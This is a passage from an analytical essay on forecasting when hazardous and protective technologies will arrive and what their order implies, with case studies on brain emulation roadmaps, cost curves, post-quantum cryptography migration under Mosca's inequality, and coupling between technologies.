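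The main path also changes with hindsight. Huenteler and colleagues repeated the analysis year by year, each time using only the patents filed up to then. The share of patents that had dropped off the main path five years later did not stay below half until 1991. A funder who used the method in the early 1980s to find the problems that mattered could easily have backed work that the industry soon left behind. (Huenteler and colleagues call the main path the "critical path", but they mean the chain with the heaviest citations, which need not be the chain that determines when a technology arrives.)

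More data wouldn't solve the underlying problem, because a citation shows only that an inventor or patent examiner saw a connection with earlier work, while a dependency means that nobody could have done the later work without it. To establish a dependency, a researcher would have to know what would have happened without the earlier work, and each industry has only one history. Routes that nobody tried left no patents, and some routes that people took are also missing because turbine makers usually keep their blade production methods secret.

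Patents are more useful for disproving a dependency than for proving one. If experts claim that engineers must solve X before Y, but somebody patented a working solution to Y before anyone solved X, the claim is wrong. Patents also identify people who have worked on each problem and who can explain what stopped them.

### Asking the people who do the work

Experts are worth asking mainly because they can describe untried routes to a technology. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) sets out a way to ask them about AI. The method is meant to find *canaries*, early achievements that would warn of larger changes to come, as canaries once warned miners of bad air.

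The first step is to ask experts about the limits of their current methods. Machine-learning researchers know where today's methods fail, though they have no special knowledge of how to reach human-level AI. Each failure can be restated as a milestone. To map a harmful use, such as manipulating elections, the proposal is to interview people who run online influence campaigns, who know what holds them back. The experts then draw arrows between the milestones, discuss them, and vote if they can't agree. The last step is to look for milestones with many outgoing arrows, and for bottlenecks that no alternative route avoids.

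*Artificial Canaries* tried the method on a small scale. The two researchers took their milestones from earlier interviews with 25 experts in fields such as computer science and neuroscience. They drew the arrows themselves, and they call the result far from definitive. They suggested three canaries for AI that performs at the level of an average adult on economically relevant tasks: flexible memory, which they expected to help a system keep learning and revise old interpretations; representations that separate the elements of an input; and the ability to reason about things that can't be seen. Since no group of experts built or checked this graph, it illustrates the method but provides little evidence about how accurate the method is.

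A critical path also needs stricter arrows than this method uses. Here, an arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A will allow further progress on B, which is often true even when researchers could solve the two problems in either order. A better test is whether a well-funded group could solve B if nobody ever solved A. If it could, the arrow should be removed or become one of several "any of these" links. It would also help to have each expert draw a graph alone before the group meets, as *Artificial Canaries* allows, because a group that starts from one drawing may never notice where its members disagree.

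The canary rule is meant for choosing which problems to watch, and it can be a bad guide to which ones to fund. In the example with three problems, A has two outgoing arrows, while B and C have one each, so A would be the canary. News of a solution to A would be a good warning that D was about to arrive, but a funder who sped up A would lengthen the exposure period. Cremer and Whittlestone also acknowledge that mapping milestones could speed up the work they want to monitor, because a good map of what a technology needs is useful to the people building it. Their graph has no durations, so it can't provide a critical path, and they leave adding timescales to future work.

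### A roadmap for whole brain emulation

To make an engineering roadmap, engineers specify what the finished machine must do, divide it into components, and compare what each component requires with what people can already achieve. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) does this for a technology that does not yet exist. The technology would scan a particular brain in detail and turn the scan into software that behaves in essentially the same way as that brain.

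The roadmap grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in 2007 with specialists in neuroscience, scanning and computing. Sandberg and Bostrom followed a rule from the writer Nick Szabo, that anyone who designs an untested technology should also list what might be wrong with the design and which experiments would find out. Emulation needs three capabilities, and each has parts of its own:

- Scanning: researchers must preserve a brain, cut it into pieces without losing track of the cells that cross each cut, and image all of it. The workshop's consensus was that this would need a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres.
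- Interpretation: software must correct distortions in the images, trace the cells, find the synapses where they connect, and estimate how each cell and synapse behaves. Neuroscientists must supply the equations.
- Computing power: a computer must hold the model in memory, run it at a useful speed and move data quickly between processors. The model also needs a simulated body and surroundings.

Surprisingly, Sandberg and Bostrom found hardly any cases where researchers had to complete one of these capabilities before starting another. The resulting graph therefore consists roughly of three long parallel chains that meet at the end in an "all of these" link, and the critical path is the chain that finishes last.

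Some influences between the chains are hard to draw as arrows. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that slow progress in one area reduces demand for results in the others, and with it their funding. If nobody can interpret a large scan, few people will pay for faster scanners.

All three capabilities also depend on how much detail an emulation needs. The workshop's consensus ranged from modelling when each neuron fires to modelling the concentrations of chemicals inside it, and a few participants thought that proteins might matter too. If the coarser level is enough, scans need to capture less, models are simpler and computers can be smaller. This question should have its own point on the graph because the answer affects how long nearly everything else takes, even though a list of the machine's parts would leave it out.

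Sandberg and Bostrom also considered who would pay for each part. The mass market would drive computing regardless of interest in emulation. Research budgets would support microscopy and image processing, but less reliably. A few areas had hardly any outside support, including handling large numbers of tissue blocks, very fast scanning, and software that identifies cells, synapses and connections. They judged that these areas needed the most help and that progress in them would be the hardest to forecast. Adding funding sources to a dependency graph is useful because a funder can change little where the computer industry already spends far more.

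### What follows from the order

Brain emulation needs advances in hardware, scanning and neuroscience, which could be ready in any order. Which one is ready last affects more than the date emulation arrives. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, simulated 100,000 futures by drawing random values for each requirement. In every one, emulation arrives when the last of the three is ready.

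If computing power is the last requirement to be met, people should have plenty of warning. Researchers will already have emulated small animals, and everyone will be able to see that only the cost of computing prevents human emulations. The first human emulations will be few and expensive.

If neuroscience comes last, the change could be abrupt. Scanners and computers might be ready years earlier, and outsiders might conclude that the field has failed and stop watching it. Once somebody works out how to turn a scan into a working model, cheap computers would make it possible to run many copies immediately, or to run them very fast.

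If scanning is the last technology to be ready, there may again be more computing power than one emulation needs. Sandberg suggests that a few scanned brains might then become the templates for a great many emulations. The choice of whom to scan first would therefore be very important.

If computing is ready before neuroscience, falling prices can make many emulations affordable as soon as the first one is possible. Suppose that the computing for one emulation costs $1 billion when the first project can afford it, and that the price halves every two years. $1 billion buys one emulation if computing was the last requirement. If neuroscience takes another twenty years, the price halves ten times, and the same money buys about a thousand on the first day. Some runs of Sandberg's model produce billions of emulations for $1 million, but he is unsure how seriously to take them.

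In the successful runs, hardware came last 56 percent of the time, neuroscience 35 percent and scanning 8 percent. When Sandberg used different data on the cost of computing, neuroscience came last 51 percent of the time, hardware 32 percent and scanning 17 percent. He describes the inputs as largely his own guesses, so these percentages are weak evidence about which capability will come last, but the reasoning about what would follow in each case doesn't depend on them.

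The order in which problems are solved can thus matter within a single technology, even without a separate protective one. A funder who wants emulation to arrive gradually has a reason to support scanning and neuroscience early, so that computing is more likely to be the last problem solved. But early support could also make emulation arrive sooner, which leaves less time to prepare. Whether the extra warning from a gradual arrival is worth the lost time depends on how people would use each, and on the research's other effects. For example, it might help somebody build brain-inspired AI first.

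### How far each prerequisite has come

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reviewed progress seventeen years after the roadmap. They divide the work differently, into recording the activity of living brains, mapping their structure, and building models that run. The 2008 roadmap relied on deducing how cells behave from the scan. Zanichelli and colleagues regard that deduction as an unsolved problem, so they treat recording as a requirement in its own right. They report the following progress:

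| Animal | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded, cell by cell | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | About ten complete maps | About 50% of neurons | Reproduce basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | Whole adult brain, checked for errors | Tens of thousands of neurons | Predict responses in feeding and grooming circuits |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain imaged, checking under way | About 80% of the brain | Reproduce some circuits and reflexes |
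| Mouse | 1 mm³, or 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million neurons, or 1% | Detailed pieces of cortex |
| Human | 1 mm³, or 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny volumes, in patients | Human-scale test runs with simplified neurons |

Scanning has improved steadily and could advance by several routes. Electron microscopes produced nearly all the existing maps that show individual synapses. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve fine detail, and it preserves labels that identify particular proteins. X-ray microscopes may eventually image thick blocks quickly. The graph joins these methods with an "any of these" link, so a setback in one need not stop progress.

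Cost and data volume are still large obstacles. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing a neuron cost about $16,500 in the first worm map and about $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 each, the roughly 100 million neurons of a mouse would cost $10 billion, and the real figure could be higher because mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. The images of one mouse brain would fill about an exabyte (a million terabytes), and those of a human brain would need at least 2,000 times as much storage.

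The slowest part of mapping a brain has been proofreading, in which people correct the software's errors in tracing each cell. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes two ways to reduce this work. The nonprofit E11 Bio has developed protein barcodes that give each neuron a distinct colour, and Google's tracing tool PATHFINDER can proofread about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. At that rate, a cubic millimetre would take a little under two years and a mouse brain about 850 years. But different computers can work on different pieces at the same time, so very little of this delay is serial time, and spending more money could remove most of it.

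Computing power looks much less likely to be the last requirement for brain emulation to be met than it did in Sandberg's first set of results. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain made of simple model neurons would need about 0.1 petaflops, or 100 trillion operations a second, which a single top current chip can supply. It would also need one to two terabytes of memory, while such a chip holds 288 gigabytes, so the model would have to be spread over four to seven chips. For larger brains, the main limits are memory and the speed of the connections between chips. These estimates assume simple neurons, and computing could become the bottleneck again if an emulation has to include the chemistry inside each cell.

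Interpretation has the most serious obstacles. Nobody has yet recorded every spike from more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording of this kind to remain extremely hard in mammals for the foreseeable future. Researchers can take as long as they need to scan a dead brain, but they must record from a living one without damaging it. For mammals, they will therefore have to infer much of what each cell does from its structure and molecules, and nobody yet knows how. A LessWrong memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, likewise lists scanning and "functionalization" as the two requirements for emulation.

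On this evidence, neuroscience is the most likely of the three to come last, the case where Sandberg expected the least warning. Research on the worm and the fly makes a complete surprise less likely, because predicting how a fly's brain behaves from its wiring and molecules would show outsiders that the missing step is close. But that result could come when computers can already run large numbers of emulations.

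The roadmap's list of parts has held up well, but its forecast of where help would come from was less accurate. Sandberg and Bostrom listed software for identifying synapses and connections among the areas with little outside support. Advances in AI have since provided much of what was needed, and software detected all 523 million synapses in the mapped cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. Roadmaps are prone to this error because their writers know their own field best. A funder can reduce the risk by checking, for each problem, whether a much larger industry is working on something similar.

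We don't yet know how much detail an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues propose to find out by studying worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies. They would record the wiring, molecules and activity of the same individual animal, then test which details a model can do without. Such data sets are very rare. The researchers estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation, so a few more groups collecting this kind of data could lead to an answer much sooner.

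## Estimating when a problem will be solved

A dependency graph can't show which chain of problems is longest until somebody estimates how long each problem will take. Estimating is fairly easy for work like proofreading a brain map, where researchers know the speed and can measure how much is left. It is much harder for a problem like inferring what a neuron does from its structure, because nobody has solved one like it before.

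### Problems of unknown difficulty

In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt suggests a way to estimate the chance of success when people know almost nothing about a problem. He assumes that each problem has a fixed difficulty, D, and that researchers will solve it when their total spending reaches D. If they don't know even the order of magnitude of D, he treats it as roughly *log-uniform*, so D is as likely to lie between $10 million and $20 million as between $100 million and $200 million. Before work starts, every doubling of total spending therefore has the same chance of success.

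Spending without success changes the odds, because it rules out the low values of D. Suppose that D can't be higher than some ceiling U, and that researchers have already spent x. D then lies somewhere between x and U. The chance that it lies between x and 2x, so that doubling the spending solves the problem, is

ln 2 / ln(U/x),

provided that 2x is no more than U. If U is $1 billion and researchers have spent $10 million, the next doubling has a chance of 0.693 / 4.605, or about 15 percent. If they have spent $100 million, the chance is 0.693 / 2.303, or about 30 percent.

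The second doubling is more likely to succeed, but it costs ten times as much. The chance of success from one more dollar is 1 / (x ln(U/x)). After $10 million of spending, the next $1 million therefore has about a 2.2 percent chance of solving the problem, compared with about 0.4 percent after $100 million.

Under the same model, if a field has spent $10 million so far and continues to spend $10 million a year, there is an even chance of a solution within nine years. There is a one-in-ten chance of a solution within about seven months, and a one-in-ten chance that it takes more than 62 years. Writing "nine years" on a dependency graph would hide nearly all of this uncertainty. Doubling the annual budget would halve all three times, but only if money can replace time, which it can't for serial work.

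### When the log-uniform estimate is unreasonable

Cotton-Barratt intends the model for people who are very unsure about a problem's difficulty, D. As a rough test, he suggests that they should put at most a 30 percent chance on D lying between X and 10X, for any amount X. A log-uniform range that ends at $1 billion passes this test only if it starts below about $460,000. Someone who is confident that a problem will cost between $50 million and $200 million should use that range instead.

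The ceiling can also produce absurd results. With U at $1 billion, the formula implies that a field that has spent $500 million is certain to succeed with the next $500 million. Cotton-Barratt discusses an alternative without a ceiling, the Pareto distribution, which other researchers had proposed for the difficulty of building general-purpose AI. In that model, the next doubling of spending has the same chance of success however much people have already spent. If the Pareto model matches the formula's 15 percent chance after $10 million, it still gives 15 percent after $100 million, where the formula gives 30 percent. The 30 percent figure therefore depends heavily on the choice of ceiling.

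Some problems may also be impossible. Suppose that, before work began, people saw a 20 percent chance that a problem was impossible, and otherwise thought D was log-uniform between $1 million and $1 billion. After $10 million without success, the chance that the problem is impossible rises to 27 percent, and doubling total spending has an 11 percent chance of solving it. After $100 million, these chances are 43 and 17 percent. Failure still improves the odds for the next doubling, but by much less than if the problem were known to be solvable.

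The model also fits poorly when people know more about the work. If a project includes $50 million of routine testing, it can't cost less than that. If a slow method would certainly work for $200 million, the only uncertainty is whether somebody will find a cheaper one. Researchers may also know they are several steps from a solution. Cotton-Barratt thinks this last kind of knowledge has little effect on whether extra funding is worthwhile. But it affects a forecast of dates, since it rules out the seven-month solution in the example above.

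### Costs that fall steadily

Some technologies depend on a component becoming cheap enough, rather than on a discovery. Forecasts of cost have a much better record than forecasts of discoveries. The simplest method uses a generalised form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under *Wright's law*, also called the experience curve, cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles.

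Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these and other rules on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They chose a past year, fitted each rule to the data available up to then, and compared its forecasts with later costs. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as good. The two are hard to tell apart because total production tends to double at regular intervals.

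The errors grew with the length of the forecast. Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. So the ten-year forecast was useful, but the twenty-year range was too wide to settle whether solar power would be cheaper than coal, which then cost about 5 cents.

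Later work made it possible to state these uncertainties in advance. Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) found that one formula described the spread of forecast errors for all 53 technologies it studied. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that in tests of roughly 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies, errors were about the predicted size up to twenty years ahead.

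Converting a cost forecast into an arrival date adds another source of error. Suppose a technology becomes practical when a component falls to 30 percent of its present cost. If the cost falls by 10 percent a year, the fall takes ln 0.3 / ln 0.9, or about 11 years. At 15 percent a year it takes about 7 years, and at 5 percent about 23.

Choosing the wrong rate can be a serious mistake. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine modelling teams had produced them for studies of climate policy. The average projection was 2.6 percent a year and all were below 6 percent, but costs fell by 15 percent a year. At that rate, costs fell 23 percent in about 20 months, which would have taken ten years at the average projected rate. The teams did not present their projections as forecasts, but a published forecast from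 2010 that used Wright's law was far more accurate than any of them.

This success doesn't carry over to most research problems. Way and colleagues note that the inflation-adjusted costs of most technologies have stayed roughly constant rather than declining steadily. They also point out that the cost of an improving technology can be predictable even when the inventions that reduce it are not. A technology that nobody has built has no past costs from which to extrapolate.

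### Advances that come in jumps

A funder usually needs to know which of several advances will come first, so a good forecast of the average rate may not be enough. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, tested this kind of forecast on electronic components. They used about 1.74 million product records from two distributors to follow 204 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each, they tracked the level reached by roughly the best 1 percent of products each year, and counted an advance when that level rose to at least 1.26 times its previous record.

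M'Hamdi and Jeong studied a smaller set of 29 capabilities in detail and found that 49 of the 63 periods of advance lasted a single year. When a capability advanced, on average 79 percent of its improvement over three years came in the first year. They call this pattern *punctuated equilibrium*, after a theory in biology that species stay stable for long periods and change in short bursts. Part of the pattern comes from their method, which tracks record levels, and a record can only stay the same or rise.

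They then tried to predict which capabilities would advance in each year from 2005 to 2023, using only data from earlier years. One model used four facts about each capability's history, including its recent progress and the time since its last advance. A second model added twenty facts about the market, such as how many manufacturers were competing near the top and whether related capabilities had just advanced.

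The extra information made the forecasts worse in 15 of the 19 years. Each model's score was the chance that it ranked a capability that advanced above one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The second model scored 0.042 lower on average and was also overconfident. In 40 cases it put the chance of an advance between 30 and 40 percent, but only four of those capabilities advanced.

Even the simpler model did poorly. Its *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted chance and the outcome, was 0.0980, where lower is better. Advances occurred in 10.9 percent of cases, and giving every capability a 10.9 percent chance every year would have scored 0.0975. Nobody could have known that rate in advance, but the comparison suggests that the model's estimates were little better than a good guess at the average. M'Hamdi and Jeong also found no reliable sign that a capability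 became more likely to advance after a long quiet period.

These results cover one industry, and the data had no prices or sales figures, which might have helped. Some test years also had very few advances. But electronics has unusually good records, and a funder who wants to forecast which of two research problems will be solved first will normally have much less evidence.

Expert forecasts don't require such records, but they can also be badly wrong. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. On average, forecasters with strong track records gave this a 2.3 percent chance of happening by 2025, and subject specialists gave it 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. The solar projections were also too slow, but both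 cases were picked for their large errors, so they can't establish that experts generally expect progress too late.

### Dates that move together

People often forecast two technologies separately and then compare the dates. This can get their order wrong, because the same cause may affect both. For example, cheaper computing speeds up research in many fields.

In the DNA-screening example, the harmful design software arrives as soon as researchers can predict a gene's function, and the screening tool arrives a year later. If prediction is equally likely to take three, six or nine years, depending on how fast computing gets cheaper, the software arrives in year 3, 6 or 9 and screening in year 4, 7 or 10. A forecaster who treated the two dates as independent would find screening coming first in three of the nine combinations, a one-in-three chance. But screening always comes a year after the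 software, even though each date is uncertain by six years.

A shared cause can also make the order less certain if it affects one technology more than the other. Suppose a hazardous technology will arrive in year 5 if computing becomes much cheaper and in year 12 if it doesn't. Its protective counterpart depends mainly on a series of safety trials that will take eight years either way, so the price of computing determines which comes first. A forecaster who averaged the hazard's two dates to get year 8.5 would expect protection to arrive six months before the hazard, but it will arrive either three years after it or four years before it.

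It is therefore better to forecast the order directly, by listing the main causes that affect both technologies and working out which would come first in each scenario. Treating the dates as independent makes sense only when the technologies share no important causes. Sandberg thinks that many technologies do develop slowly and independently, and that their order is therefore highly contingent.

Different forecasting methods can make the same errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from Wright's law and Moore's law, and found that when one was too high, the other was usually too high by a similar amount. So if both give the same date, that is only slightly better evidence than either one alone.

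### Encryption for a machine that doesn't exist yet

Researchers began working on quantum-safe encryption long before the hazard existed, which is rare for a protective problem. Much of today's encryption is *public-key cryptography*, which lets two people communicate securely without first meeting to agree on a secret key. One widely used system, RSA, depends on the difficulty of finding the factors of a very large number. In RSA-2048, that number is 2,048 binary digits long. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) puts the best attack with an ordinary computer at about 2¹¹² operations, far more than anyone can carry out.

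In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a method that would let a large quantum computer factor large numbers quickly and so break RSA encryption. The method would also break elliptic-curve cryptography, the main alternative to RSA. No such computer existed, but Shor's algorithm specified the attack exactly, so cryptographers could start designing a defence. Few hazards are this well defined decades in advance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for proposals for quantum-resistant algorithms in 2016 and published its first three standards in August 2024, thirty years after Shor's discovery.

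The date of the hazard is still very uncertain. It depends partly on how many *qubits*, the basic units of a quantum computer, an attack would need. Physical qubits make frequent errors, so a machine has to combine many of them to get one reliable qubit. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* lists a 2019 estimate that breaking RSA-2048 in eight hours would take about 20 million physical qubits.

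In 2026, researchers published much lower estimates for several kinds of hardware. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) covers superconducting chips, *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) covers qubits made from individual atoms, and *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) covers a superconducting design that suppresses one of the two main types of error.

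| Hardware | Encryption broken | Physical qubits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Superconducting, 2019 estimate | RSA-2048 | About 20 million |
| Superconducting, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Fewer than 500,000 |
| Atoms, March 2026 | RSA-2048 | About 102,000 |
| Atoms, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | About 26,000 |
| Cat qubits, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | About 23,000 |

The last machine would take 3.14 days, and a version with about 611,000 qubits would take an hour and a quarter. The estimate assumes that the suppressed type of error never happens.

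A design that needs fewer qubits won't necessarily be built sooner, since its qubits are often harder to make. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* discusses superconducting designs with fewer than 100,000 qubits, but each qubit would need connections to many others, including distant ones. According to the paper, a simpler machine with half a million qubits is probably easier to build.

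Better methods can make the hazard arrive much sooner, even if hardware improves no faster. Suppose that the largest suitable machine has 1,000 good qubits and that this number doubles every year. Machines would reach 20 million qubits in about 14 years, but 23,000 in only four and a half. A forecaster who extended the hardware trend but kept the old target of 20 million would predict the hazard nearly ten years too late.

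No one is known to have a quantum computer that can break widely used public-key cryptography, according to MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses*. But The Korea Times' *Why the race is on to protect encryption from AI* (2026) reports that some experts see a significant chance of one between 2029 and 2031.

### Mosca's inequality

The defence has to be ready well before the machine, because attackers can copy encrypted messages now and keep them until they can read them. Better encryption later does nothing for messages that somebody has already copied. The cryptographer Michele Mosca turned this into a simple rule. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the years needed to move to new encryption, and z the years until a capable machine exists. There is a problem if

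x + y > z.

Suppose that data must stay secret for 10 years, migration takes 8, and a capable machine arrives in 15.

1. Until year 8, some messages still use the old encryption.
2. A message sent just before the end of year 8 must stay secret until year 18.
3. From year 15, anyone who has both a copy of the message and the machine can read it.

The message is exposed for 10 + 8 − 15 = 3 years. Every message sent with the old encryption after year 5 is exposed for some of that time, while earlier ones stop being sensitive before the machine arrives.

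Migration ends seven years before the machine exists, so protection seems to come first. But the old messages remain a weakness until year 18, when the last of them no longer matters. For encryption, year 18 is the date to use when calculating the exposure period.

With these numbers, starting today avoids exposure only if the machine is at least 18 years away. A forecaster therefore has to estimate the chance that it arrives sooner, rather than its exact arrival date, and a modest chance may justify starting at once.

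Digital signatures, which verify who sent a message or a software update, are different because forging one requires a working machine. Somebody who only needs to check new updates has no old secrets to protect, so x is zero and an eight-year migration would finish in time.

### Why a solution takes years to deploy

NIST published post-quantum encryption standards in 2024, but most organisations still have to adopt them. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that NIST found earlier changes of encryption took 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard to full use. At that pace, the 2024 standards would reach full use between 2034 and 2044.

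The delay comes from a long series of tasks. Software developers have to add the new methods to their products, organisations have to buy those products, and technicians have to fit them into existing systems. An organisation must first find every place where it uses encryption. It may then have to wait for a supplier, or replace equipment that can't be updated. Both ends of a connection must support the new method.

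Some parts of the system have moved quickly. According to The Korea Times, the internet company Cloudflare reports that 73 percent of human traffic on its network uses quantum-safe encryption. A likely reason is that a few companies can update most web browsers automatically. The figure is a poor guide to progress on hospital equipment or industrial controls, which belong to thousands of owners.

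Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) sets out the American deadlines. The government's most sensitive systems must use quantum-safe methods for agreeing on secret keys by the end of 2030, and for signatures by the end of 2031. The target for the remaining federal systems is 2035, after which NIST's rules will no longer allow the vulnerable methods.

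Mosca's rule shows how tight this schedule is. At the end of 2026, the 2030 deadline is four years away. Suppose a capable machine arrives at the end of 2031, in five years. If a system migrates at the end of 2030, data on it that must stay secret for ten years is exposed for up to 10 + 4 − 5 = 9 years. If the system migrates at the end of 2035, the data is exposed for up to 14 years, and for the first four of those the attacker can also read new messages as they are sent. The data avoids exposure only if the machine arrives no earlier than the end of 2040 for the 2030 migration, or the end of 2045 for the 2035 migration.

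A dependency graph for a protective technology should therefore include deployment as a separate step with its own duration. In the DNA-screening example, the tool is ready in year 7, but it protects nobody until the companies that make DNA install it.

Even a published standard may not be a permanent solution, because confidence in encryption rests on experts having failed to break it. On 30 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a theoretical attack, found by one of its models, on the mathematics behind two of the NIST standards. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that a panel of 21 independent cryptographers judged the attack far short of breaking either standard. At the sizes people use, it takes much more computing power than older methods, which are themselves impractical. Anthropic said the result nevertheless lowered its long-term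 confidence in both standards.

Officials disagreed about how worrying this was. The Korea Times reports that the US National Security Agency called recent discoveries by AI companies "a significant threat" and told operators of national security systems to speed up their migration. The White House cyber office and the government's cybersecurity agency said there was no immediate or widespread threat.

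Waiting for a better standard would be a mistake, since every message sent with the old encryption adds to what attackers can store. The panel recommended continuing the migration and combining methods based on different mathematics, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. If an organisation combines two methods properly, an attacker has to break both.

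Organisations can also design systems that let them switch encryption methods quickly. In the example where the machine arrives in 15 years, cutting the migration from eight years to two would reduce x + y to 12, so no data would be exposed. If the systems still have to be rebuilt, the first migration can't be shortened this way, but a later one could be.

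## Judging what else a solution would make possible

Once a funder knows roughly when researchers will solve a problem, it still has to judge whether the solution lowers risk when people use it as intended, and what else the solution brings closer. In the DNA-screening example, predicting what a gene does lowers risk when used as intended, but it also brings the harmful design software closer, because that software depends on the same predictions.

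### Disagreement about what is protective

Even the intended use can be hard to judge. One of Nielsen's examples is the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed for the United States in the 1980s. Each superpower was deterred partly by the other's ability to strike back. Many analysts argued that a shield, though it looks purely defensive, would make a country more likely to attack first because it would have less to fear from retaliation. The Soviet Union might also have reacted rashly to the prospect of an American shield.

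Another of Nielsen's examples is the brain-computer interface, which links a person's brain directly to a machine. Some people expect it to strengthen human thinking and put people on a more equal footing with future AI, while others expect it to let companies and governments influence or dominate individuals. He has heard well-informed people call the technology "obviously" defensive and others call it "obviously" offensive.

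Opinions also change with the hazard people have in mind. In 2002, Bostrom preferred getting superintelligence before nanotechnology, partly because he hoped superintelligence would speed up defences. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call work on superintelligence protective, and wonders how much such judgements follow whichever danger the public is discussing.

Some of this ambiguity disappears when research problems are judged separately. Work on brain-computer interfaces, for example, includes both encrypting an implant's signals so that only the wearer can read them and writing signals into the brain more precisely. People who disagree about the whole technology might well agree that the encryption work is safer to fund. The missile shield is harder to divide up this way, because people disagree about how governments would behave once it worked, and choosing one engineering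 problem over another doesn't settle that.

Nielsen thinks it is often fairly clear whether an existing technology, such as flame-retardant building material, reduces risk. He recommends repeated, independent assessments of new technologies by people with different backgrounds, along with more historical study of technologies whose effects surprised everyone.

Sandberg takes up the same objection and is more hopeful. He accepts that inventors are poor judges: Hiram Maxim, asked whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, said that it would make war impossible. But Sandberg thinks that people can often anticipate a technology's effects under any of three conditions:

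- The risk comes from a defining feature. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, so people could predict how destructive a nuclear weapon would be long before anyone built one.
- The technology improves in small steps. The steadily falling cost of reading DNA, for example, suggests that people will eventually find it nearly impossible to keep their genomes private.
- The technology spreads slowly or under control, so people can see its effects and respond, as they did with cars.

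A protective technology is also easier to judge if it acts directly on the problem and people agree on how to measure success. Quantum-safe encryption meets both conditions fairly well. A missile shield doesn't act directly on the problem, because its effect on the risk of war depends on what rival governments do. Sandberg expects general-purpose technologies to be the hardest to judge, because they have many indirect effects, some good and some bad.

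### The work that Soviet censors let through

In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that don't reflect radar. According to Sandberg, officials told Ufimtsev that the work had no significant military or economic value, and military censors saw no reason to block its open publication. American engineers translated his book and used it in developing a stealth bomber.

A funder has a harder task than the Cold War censors did. The censors were looking for exactly this kind of danger and could read the finished work, while a funder has to judge work that nobody has done yet.

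None of Sandberg's three conditions held here. Ufimtsev's theory described how waves scatter from the edges of an object, which doesn't by itself suggest an aircraft. To use it, a designer also needed enough computing power to compare shapes and a way to fly whichever shape scattered the least. There was no earlier, weaker stealth bomber to extrapolate from. Once the book was in print, nobody could control who read it.

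A reviewer who asked only what the theory was for would have found little cause for concern. It might have been more useful to ask what an aircraft designer would still lack after reading it, and whether another country was close to having the rest. Answering those questions requires looking at the dependency graphs of technologies the researcher never had in mind. We can't tell from this case how often such surprises happen, because nobody keeps a list of the papers that censors passed and that turned out to be harmless.

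### What coupling measures

To put a number on coupling, take some piece of work that makes a protective technology arrive *p* years sooner and a hazardous one *h* years sooner. The coupling of that work is

*h* / *p*.

In the DNA example, the coupling was 1 for work on prediction and 0 for work on testing. If work speeds up the hazard but doesn't change when the protective technology arrives, the ratio has no finite value, and the work does harm with no offsetting benefit.

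Coupling is therefore a property of a particular piece of work rather than of a pair of technologies. It can also be stronger in one direction than the other. Progress on rockets for spaceflight may bring missiles much closer, while work on a missile's warhead does little to advance spaceflight.

The term "coupled" comes from *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), which applies it to two technologies when developing one has "a robust tendency to lead to the development of the other". Bostrom writes that people may have to build the unwanted technology first, or that it may be such an obvious next step that somebody is sure to take it.

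### When promoting brain emulation could backfire

Bostrom's main example is whole brain emulation, which he compares with two other forms the first human-level machine intelligence might take. *Synthetic AI* is designed without copying biology. *Neuromorphic AI* borrows parts of the brain's design but doesn't reproduce a brain accurately enough to be an emulation.

Suppose that emulation would be the safest of the three and neuromorphic AI the most dangerous. Bostrom supports the second assumption by arguing that engineers who copy pieces of the brain may not understand how the result works, and that it wouldn't have human motives by default. Promoting emulation could still be a mistake, because the research might produce neuromorphic AI first. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (Bostrom, 2014), he thought efforts at emulation would probably lead to neuromorphic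 AI before they achieved even a crude copy of a mind.

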